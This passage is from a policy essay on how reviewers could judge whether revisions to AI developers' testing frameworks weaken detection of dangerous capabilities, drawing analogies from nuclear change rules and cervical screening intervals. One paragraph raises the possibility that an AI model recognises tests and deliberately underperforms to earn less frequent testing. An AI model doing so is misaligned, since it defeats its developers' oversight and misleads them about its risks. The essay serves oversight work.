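Without the limit on all changes together, a plant could make many small changes that each pass. The limit still misses some changes. When a plant updates its risk model, it may stop tracking changes that each added less than 0.05 in a million, and 200 changes just below that size would use up nearly the whole allowance. Those changes still count towards the plant's total risk once they are in the model. Changes that the plant justified only by qualitative argument never count towards the limit.

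### Asking about direction before size

Plants make many other changes, such as replacing a valve or rewriting a procedure. A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.59, specifies which of them need the NRC's approval first. It applies to the plant and procedures as described in the final safety analysis report, which explains why the plant is safe. According to the government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a plant can make a change without a licence amendment only if the change does not alter the technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria.

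Four of the criteria test for "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of a malfunction, or the consequences of either. The others cover new types of accident, malfunctions with new results, changes to the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and departures from the methods used in the safety analysis.

A plant therefore cannot rely on 50.59 to lengthen a test interval written into its technical specifications. It needs a licence amendment, unless it has moved its test frequencies into the programme described above, in which case it follows NEI 04-10. The rule also does not apply where other regulations set more specific criteria for a change, and the NRC's guidance is meant to spare plants a duplicate review then.

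NEI 96-07, the industry's guidance on applying the rule, divides the work into two stages. In the first, screening, staff ask only whether a change would adversely affect a safety-related function of the design, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or the analysis showing that it works. If there is any adverse effect, however small it seems, the change goes to the second stage, evaluation, where staff ask whether the increase is more than minimal. A change with both good and bad effects also goes to evaluation, which concentrates on the bad ones.

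This rule stops someone doing a quick check from approving a real loss because it looks small or because another change in the same package looks like an improvement. Anthropic's 2024 revision combined a longer interval with an expectation of better tests. Under a rule like this, the longer interval alone would have required a full evaluation.

"Minimal" is harder to define than "adverse". In 1999, NRC staff proposed counting an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory guideline. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety objected that nobody had properly justified the 10%, although staff and industry both agreed to it. The committee also raised the issue of how to manage incremental changes. A plant that used 10% of the remaining gap ten times in a row would use up 65% of the original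 gap, even though each change counted as minimal.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would let nuclear plants use risk calculations to show that an increase in accident frequency or the likelihood of a malfunction is no more than minimal. Plants would still have to maintain safety margins and layers of defence.

The advisory committee reviewed the plan later that month. ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) puts the cut-off for added core damage frequency at 0.5 in a million a year, half of what NEI 04-10 allows for one change to a test interval. The added risk in the pump example would exceed this cut-off, though it is within NEI's limit. The committee supported the rule overall but found little guidance on how a plant should judge whether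 its safety margins were still adequate. It recommended that the NRC's early audits of "licensee self-approvals" focus on those judgements.

The proposal still seems to be pending. The NRC's chairman was aiming for the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In late October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the same executive order.

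### England's move from three years to five

Cervical screening in England used to rely on cytology, which means examining a sample of cells for abnormalities. Almost all cervical cancers start with a lasting infection by human papillomavirus (HPV), and England now tests for the virus first and examines the cells only if it is present. Since July 2025, women aged 25 to 49 who test negative for HPV have been due their next test after five years instead of three. Women over 50 already had a five-year interval.

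In 2006, Cuzick and colleagues pooled European and North American studies and found that the HPV test detected 96% of moderate and severe precancerous changes, compared with 53% for cytology. But the HPV test gives more false alarms, which is one reason laboratories still examine the cells in positive samples.

Putting these sensitivities into the formula for mean delay, T(1/s − 1/2), gives a rough comparison:

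| Test | Interval | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cytology | 3 years | 4.2 years |
| HPV | 3 years | 1.6 years |
| HPV | 5 years | 2.7 years |

The exact figures mean little, because the formula assumes independent misses and ignores the many precancerous changes that disappear without treatment. But they do show that whether detection became faster or slower depends on which earlier programme is used for comparison. Five-yearly HPV testing finds precancer sooner than three-yearly cytology did. However, England had completed its switch to HPV testing by the end of 2019, so the 2025 change on its own made detection slower. The case for the change is that the remaining risk is small, and smaller than the risk the programme used to accept.

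A screener could face the same choice if an AI developer improved its tests one year and lengthened the interval between them the next. The two revisions together might improve detection even though the second weakens it. The developer might also use one improvement twice, first to justify a longer interval and later to justify fewer tasks. Limits on the combined effect of all changes, like those in NEI 04-10, are meant to prevent this.

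The evidence for the longer interval came largely from a pilot that began in 2013, in which some English laboratories used HPV testing for part of their screening and kept cytology for the rest. Rebolj and colleagues reported the results for more than 1.3 million women in the *BMJ* in 2022. Among women under 50 who had tested negative, doctors found severe precancer or cancer at the next screening round in 1.21 per 1,000 after an HPV test and 4.52 per 1,000 after cytology.

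Most of these younger women returned after about three years, so the comparison does not directly show what happens after five. If the HPV figure rose in proportion to time, it would be about 2.0 per 1,000 at five years, which is still less than half the cytology figure at three years.

In 2014, Ronco and colleagues pooled four randomised European trials with about 176,000 women. Among women who had tested negative at the start, 8.7 per 100,000 in the HPV groups had developed invasive cancer after five and a half years, compared with 15.4 per 100,000 in the cytology groups after only three and a half. There were few cancers and the margins of error overlap, but this is close to the comparison the policy needed.

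The pilot also identified women for whom the longer interval would be a mistake. They had tested positive for HPV with no abnormal cells, then negative at an early repeat test. At their next routine screen, 5.39 per 1,000 had severe precancer or cancer, more than four times the rate among women who had been negative from the start. Rebolj and colleagues recommended keeping these women on a three-year interval, so women of the same age can have different intervals depending on their results.

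Researchers also count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative test and before the next screen is due. In the pilot, women under 50 had 1.31 interval cancers per 100,000 women per year after a negative HPV test and 2.90 after negative cytology. England's screening programme audits the screening histories of women who develop cervical cancer. If the five-year interval leads to more cancers than expected, the registers should eventually show the increase.

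### What AI developers could borrow

In the first stage of NEI 96-07, a reviewer determines only whether a change makes things worse, which is often possible without precise numbers. A review of an AI framework could start the same way.

England also measured the better test's performance before lengthening the interval, and had used the test nationally for more than five years before making testing less frequent. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its interval first, to give its teams time to improve the tests. A developer could instead keep the old interval while it runs its quick and careful tests side by side on several models, then publish how much more capability the careful test found. This would not reveal the careful test's true sensitivity, but it would show whether there was any gain to offset the longer wait. Until then, the developer could reasonably assume no gain, as NEI does when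 data are missing.

A developer that lengthens the interval between assessments and then counts the capabilities they missed should decide in advance, as nuclear plants do, what would make it return to the old interval. Otherwise, the people who argued for the longer interval will decide whether a particular miss was bad luck.

### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear plant can estimate a pump's failure rate, λ, from years of records on similar pumps, and tripling that estimate is a reasonable allowance for error. Nobody has comparable records of AI models crossing capability thresholds, so a plausible range for the rate of crossings might span a factor of ten or more. There is also no agreed limit on the added risk, so even with a good estimate, a reviewer would not know whether to accept the change.

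AI models also change faster than what these two fields test. A pump that passes today is the same pump next quarter, and a negative HPV result remains informative for a long time because an infection usually takes many years to cause cancer. An AI developer may have replaced the model it tested before the next assessment is due. Three successful tests in a row are good evidence about a pump, but after three clean assessments of increasingly capable models, the fourth model may still be the first to cross a dangerous capability threshold. Neither field's evidence therefore supports a particular interval for AI, whether three months or six.

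Pumps and viruses can't detect that they are being tested. Testing can wear out a pump, but engineers can measure that wear and account for it. An AI model could recognise a test and deliberately underperform, building up a clean record that leads the developer to test less often. Monitoring would not correct this mistake if it relied on the same tests.

Finally, crossings are rare. Interval cancers were so rare that the English pilot needed more than a million women to compare them, and a developer might see only a handful of crossings in several years. Even if it caught the first five in time, its true detection probability could still be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the longer interval was safe would take many years without a serious miss, though a single one could show that it was a mistake.

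## A procedure for separating real losses from harmless changes

AI developers already have rules about who approves a revision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the Board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees. Material updates to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. Neither company describes how approvers should judge whether an edit makes the tests worse.

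A screener could separate real losses from harmless changes in six steps. Some of the steps have precedents. The others follow from the arithmetic of detection rather than from a published proposal, so they are not an established standard.

| Step | What the screener does | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists every edit by the part of testing it affects, such as spacing, scope, elicitation or scoring | GovAI reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite change by change; sorting by part of the assessment is new |
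| 2 | Compares the least testing that the old and new texts allow | Not from a published proposal |
| 3 | Looks for crossings that the old text would have caught and the new one would miss or catch later | The nuclear screening rule, which asks about direction before size |
| 4 | Estimates the size of the loss as a range | Not from a published proposal |
| 5 | Asks for evidence of any claimed gain in sensitivity | The practice of nuclear plants and cervical screening programmes |
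| 6 | Records "no loss", "loss" or "cannot tell" for each edit, and lists claimed gains separately | GovAI listed its concerns and its reasons for optimism separately; the three verdicts are new |

Listing losses and gains separately is useful because people weigh them differently. GovAI's first reaction to the 2026 rewrite was "rather negative" but became more positive on closer study. A reader who disagrees with GovAI's overall judgment can still use both of its lists.

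### Three edits, worked through

Suppose a developer promises to assess its models each time their effective compute has grown fourfold since the last assessment, and to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. It then publishes a revision that changes fourfold to sixfold, replaces "fine-tuned versions" with "appropriate elicitation", and adds a sentence to explain that the interval runs from the end of the last assessment. The developer says the revision will give its teams time to build better tests. Growth in effective compute is the only thing in the framework that triggers an assessment.

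In step 1, the screener lists the first and third edits under spacing and the second under elicitation. Listing the third edit under spacing keeps the screener from treating it as only a definition.

For step 2, the screener can imagine a team that is behind schedule and wants to do as little as the text allows. The old text required this team to test fine-tuned versions at every fourfold increase, while the new one lets it wait for a sixfold increase and then test only with prompts, if it considers that appropriate.

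The effect of the third edit depends on facts that the text leaves out. The table shows the number of months between the starts of consecutive assessments if effective compute grows ninefold a year.

| Length of an assessment | Old gap, if staff counted from the start | Old gap, if staff counted from the end | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 7.6 | 7.6 | 9.9 |
| 4 weeks | 7.6 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
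| 3 months | 7.6 | 10.6 | 12.8 |

The third edit makes almost no difference if assessments take two days, and none if staff already counted from the end of the assessment. But if staff counted from the start and an assessment takes three months, the edit adds three months to the gap, more than the first edit adds. Compute also keeps growing during an assessment. If assessments take four weeks, the sixfold rule allows about sevenfold growth between tests, and more than eightfold if the pace of progress doubles.

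Step 3 examines particular cases in which a model crosses a capability threshold. Suppose assessments take four weeks, staff used to count the interval between them from the start of each one, and a model crosses a threshold six months after the last assessment began. Staff would test the model 1.6 months after the crossing under the old schedule and 4.7 months after it under the new one. If the capability shows up only after fine-tuning, it may go entirely undetected under the new text.

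However, comparing waits for a single crossing date can mislead. If a crossing happened eight months after the last assessment began, the wait would be 7.1 months under the old schedule, because the crossing came just after a test, but 2.7 months under the new one. Almost any change of schedule makes the wait longer for some dates and shorter for others, even if it makes tests more frequent. The screener should therefore compare the average and longest waits. With a perfect test, the new schedule raises the average from 3.8 months to 5.4 and the longest from 7.6 to 10.7.

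For step 4, suppose the screener chooses a window of three months, because that is when staff usually start using a new model. Across all the cases in the table, the longer gap lowers the chance of detection within three months by between 17% and 41%. The screener also doesn't know how many crossings show up only after fine-tuning. If tests without fine-tuning would catch between 50% and 100% as many crossings as tests with it, the revision as a whole lowers the chance by between 17% and 70%, so it reduces detection under every assumption considered here.

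At step 5, the screener considers the developer's promise of better tests. If assessments take four weeks and staff used to count from the start of each one, sensitivity would have to rise from 80% to 97% to keep the mean delay unchanged. Even a perfect test would give only a 28% chance of detection within three months, down from 32%. Better tests could still find capabilities that the old ones would never have found, so the screener should ask for results from both kinds of test on the same models.

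| Edit | Verdict | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold becomes sixfold | Loss | Time for better tests; no evidence yet |
| "Fine-tuned versions" becomes "appropriate elicitation" | Loss | Freedom to use stronger techniques; no evidence yet |
| The interval runs from the end of the last assessment | Cannot tell until the developer says how staff counted before and how long assessments take | None |

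The developer can act on this record by, for example, changing the wording to "appropriate elicitation, including at least fine-tuned versions". This would still let the developer use stronger techniques, and it would change the second verdict to "no loss".

### Old text or old practice

The verdict on the second edit is based on comparing two texts, not testing practice. If the testers had never used fine-tuned versions, deleting the promise to use them would not change any tests.

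There is good reason to compare the tests a company runs rather than the tests it promises. The risk of missing a dangerous capability depends on the tests it runs, and a promise it doesn't keep can mislead outsiders into thinking a model has passed a test that was never run. GovAI took a similar view of Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause, concluding that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

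But a screener who looked only at practice would reward developers for breaking a promise before deleting it. A developer could stop using fine-tuned versions in March and then, in September, delete its promise to use them. The screener would find no change in practice in September, because the change happened in March, when there was no revision to screen.

Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer shows how the two comparisons can differ. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer. It said its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Its revision, published at the same time, replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect results.

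In that domain, the revision probably changed little about the tests, but it removed a fixed margin that a later team might have had to respect. Anthropic wrote that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future, so the loss is worth recording even if dropping the number was sensible at the time.

The screener can compare the old text with the new to record what the developer guarantees, and past practice with planned practice to record what is likely to happen. If the developer was already breaking a promise that the revision deletes, the screener should record that as a separate breach, dated from when the developer stopped keeping the promise, so that the deletion does not erase the breach.

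When the comparisons of text and practice disagree, reviewers should use the text to decide whether a revision needs fuller review, because it is the part that outsiders can check and that will still bind the developer when different people are in charge. Reviewers can then use practice to judge how serious the loss is.

If the old text can be read in two ways, it is better to read it as staff applied it, and to record "cannot tell" if the developer won't say how they did. On its loosest reading, the old sentence in the example always allowed staff to count from the end, so step 2 would clear the third edit. Accepting the loosest reading would let a developer settle every ambiguity in its own favour without review.

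### Whether "cannot tell" should count as a loss

The developer usually has the missing facts and could supply them in a short email. If reviewers judged an edit harmless whenever they were unsure about it, the developer would have a reason to write vaguely and then not answer their questions.

Developers have accepted similar reasoning about their models. OpenAI writes that, even without direct evidence, it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. Doubt about a revision is much less alarming than doubt about a model, but it also takes much less work to investigate.

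However, being unsure whether a change is harmful is not evidence that it is. If 12 of the 15 losses a screener records are only unanswered questions, readers will find it harder to notice the three that matter. Some facts, such as a test's true sensitivity, are unavailable to everyone, so it would be unfair to hold their absence against the developer.

The screener should record "cannot tell" as a separate verdict but send the edit to the same fuller review as a loss. If the developer has the missing fact, the screener can set a deadline of perhaps two weeks for supplying it, after which the verdict becomes "loss". If nobody has the fact, step 3 may still show whether the edit makes detection more or less likely. If it doesn't, as when a longer interval between tests comes with a better test, the verdict should stay "cannot tell" until someone has compared the tests.

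### Small edits that add up

If five revisions each lower the chance of detection by 8%, together they lower it by 34%. A screener who compared each version only with the previous one, and ignored any loss below 10%, would not object to any of them. At Anthropic's pace in 2026, five revisions take less than half a year.

The screener can remedy this by comparing the newest text with the one from a year earlier as well as with its immediate predecessor. California's law and the EU code both require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so the annual review is a convenient time for this comparison.

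Edits that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose one revision exempts a model from a full assessment if the developer has published a system card for a similar model, and a later revision reduces what system cards have to contain. The first edit seems reasonable because the system cards are thorough, and the second because nothing important seems to depend on them. After judging the individual edits, the screener should therefore repeat steps 2 and 3 for the whole framework.

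With a fixed starting point, the comparison keeps treating some old rules as losses even though they were worth dropping. For example, Anthropic's rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation would count as a loss every year, even if its testers now do far more. The screener can remove an old rule from the comparison once the developer has shown that the replacement is at least as good.

### What false alarms cost

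A fuller review takes time from people who could otherwise be testing models. The larger problem may be that developers stop correcting their frameworks. If clarifying an ambiguous sentence leads to a month of questions, the author's safest choice is to leave it ambiguous.

Anthropic may have made a change like this. Its first policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. In 2024, the company replaced them with tasks it considered a stronger test, but it didn't revise the policy's text first, as one reading of the policy required. It later reported this as a shortfall. A screener would have been right to ask about the change, but a procedure that discouraged Anthropic from improving the test would have made detection worse.

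Anthropic's 2024 revision also stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance. The company said its most accurate tests changed too often for the Board to approve each one beforehand. That is a fair objection to screening every change to the tests, but it does not apply to changes in the minimum a developer promises.

Screening can also penalise developers for being precise. A developer that promises "fine-tuned versions" must defend any later change to that wording, while one that wrote "appropriate elicitation" from the start never has to revise it. GovAI describes a similar incentive in Anthropic's old policy, which gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed because doing so could force it to adopt very costly protections or pause.

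A quick route for harmless edits would reduce these burdens. If an edit corrects a typo, or can only add testing or oversight, the screener can stop after step 2. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, which gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, would pass in minutes. A developer should also be free to start using a better test immediately and update the text later, as long as it keeps running the old test until the screener has seen results from both.

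### What the law requires developers to explain

An outside screener depends on what developers publish, and some of that is now a legal duty.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the AI Act |
| Regular review of the framework | At least yearly | Yearly | At least yearly, and sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework or the developer's adherence to it |
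| After a revision | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Publish the new text and a justification, if the change is material | Keep a changelog saying how and why the framework changed, for any update |
| Who sees the framework | The public, with redactions | The public | The EU's AI Office in full, within five business days; the public may get a summary |

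The Californian duties to review the framework yearly and justify changes come from *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) and apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not define a "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so a developer could decide that the third edit in the example is a clarification and needs no justification. A sensible reading would treat any edit as material unless the screener could record "no loss".

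New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the law as close to California's, with a few important differences. Davis Polk reports the same duty to republish a materially changed framework with a justification, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* also mentions a 30-day deadline.

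Penalties in New York are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first penalty would be at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for even the smallest developer that counts as large, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

The 30 days also let a developer start testing less before the public learns that the rules have changed. Anthropic goes further by promising to publish each new version of its policy on or before the date it takes effect.

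A screener must also check which document the law covers. OpenAI's framework under California's law is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the better-known *Preparedness Framework*. GovAI notes that Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A company might therefore be able to weaken the testing promises in its main policy without a legal duty to justify the change. This is debatable because OpenAI says its two documents together describe its practices. California also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

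### The EU code's own minimums

California requires large developers to describe how they assess dangerous capabilities but does not set how often or how thoroughly they must test. The EU code sets both, in the part reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Subject | What signatories agree to do |
|---|---|
| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market |
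| After a material change | Assess the model again if the change undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, and finish before releasing a deliberate change |
| Most capable public models | Send the AI Office an updated report, based on a full assessment, at least every six months |
| Between full assessments | Run lighter tests at trigger points that the framework describes and justifies |
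| Elicitation | At least match what relevant attackers could draw out of the model, and the tools it will have in expected use |
| Time for testers | Allow enough for the test, with at least 20 business days suitable in most cases |

These minimums would reduce some of the losses in the invented revision. If the relevant attackers could fine-tune the model, a signatory could not treat prompts alone as "appropriate elicitation" in a full assessment. For the developer's most capable public models, the six-month rule would also come due before the sixfold rule, so the wider spacing would matter mainly for models still in development. But the third edit looks worse. Twenty business days is four weeks, so a signatory is unlikely to finish an assessment in two days.

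The code leaves several gaps. The lighter tests need not meet its standards for elicitation. A developer can skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and other resources have not changed, or if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month. The code does not specify what happens if that release is delayed.

A third exemption covers "similarly safe or safer" models. To qualify, a model must score no higher than an already accepted model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee the model causing harm in a materially different way, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. A model that qualifies does not need updates every six months, outside evaluation or a published summary.

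This avoids repeating work for a model that is nearly identical to an old one. But if a benchmark is saturated, two models can get the same score while differing in ability. It also appears that a model that qualifies can become the accepted model the next one is compared with, once it has been through its own full assessment. Small gains could then add up, so a screener should ask the developer to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated.

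OpenAI's public wording is looser than the code's in places. The code ends the first exemption if a model's capabilities, tendencies or resources change, while OpenAI mentions only capabilities that have "materially changed". OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run the lighter tests, which the code requires. These differences may not affect OpenAI's testing, because the public document is a summary and OpenAI separately promises an update if the way it uses a model materially increases risk. Among screeners, only the AI Office can check the full version.

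### What outsiders still cannot see

A redline, which marks every word that changed, is the best starting point for step 1. Anthropic's website has redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, its two largest revisions. For those two, the screener has to match old and new rules by hand, though a redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read anyway. A changelog can help, but the screener still needs both texts because a changelog can be incomplete, as OpenAI's was when it left out the twofold rule.

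System cards show some of what developers do in practice. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, California requires it to publish, in a system card or elsewhere, summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law does not require test dates, token budgets or staff time. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

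Regulators see more than developers have to publish. The EU's AI Office receives an account of how a signatory to the code elicited each model's abilities and what resources the testers had, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The code also makes signatories assess whether they have followed their own frameworks and, if not, why. These assessments would answer many questions about past practice, but the code does not require signatories to publish them. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

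Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a model the company has judged to be past its threshold for automated research. The reviewers would get an almost unredacted copy and could publish their views on it. The company's examples of details that reviewers must keep confidential do not include test dates.

The invented revision gives a rough idea of which disclosures would help most. The table shows how much the range from step 4 narrows as the developer answers questions.

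| What the developer discloses | Fall in the chance of detection within three months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% to 70% |
| Assessments take four weeks | 21% to 65% |
| Assessments take four weeks, and staff used to count from the start | 29% to 65% |
| Testers will still use fine-tuned versions | 17% to 41% |
| All of these | 29% |

In this example, the most useful fact is whether the testers will keep using fine-tuned versions, because the screener knew little about what the tests would lose without them. For a cyber assessment, the token budget could matter just as much. The developer could disclose either in a sentence. Staff time is harder to interpret, because 100 hours of a specialist's work may reveal more than 1,000 hours of routine testing.

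The developer could also easily publish the start and end dates of its last few assessments, which would reveal little to competitors or attackers. Readers could then see how long assessments take and how often they happen. If the developer also published the growth in compute between assessments, as a multiple to avoid revealing a model's size, readers could see how staff had been counting the interval.
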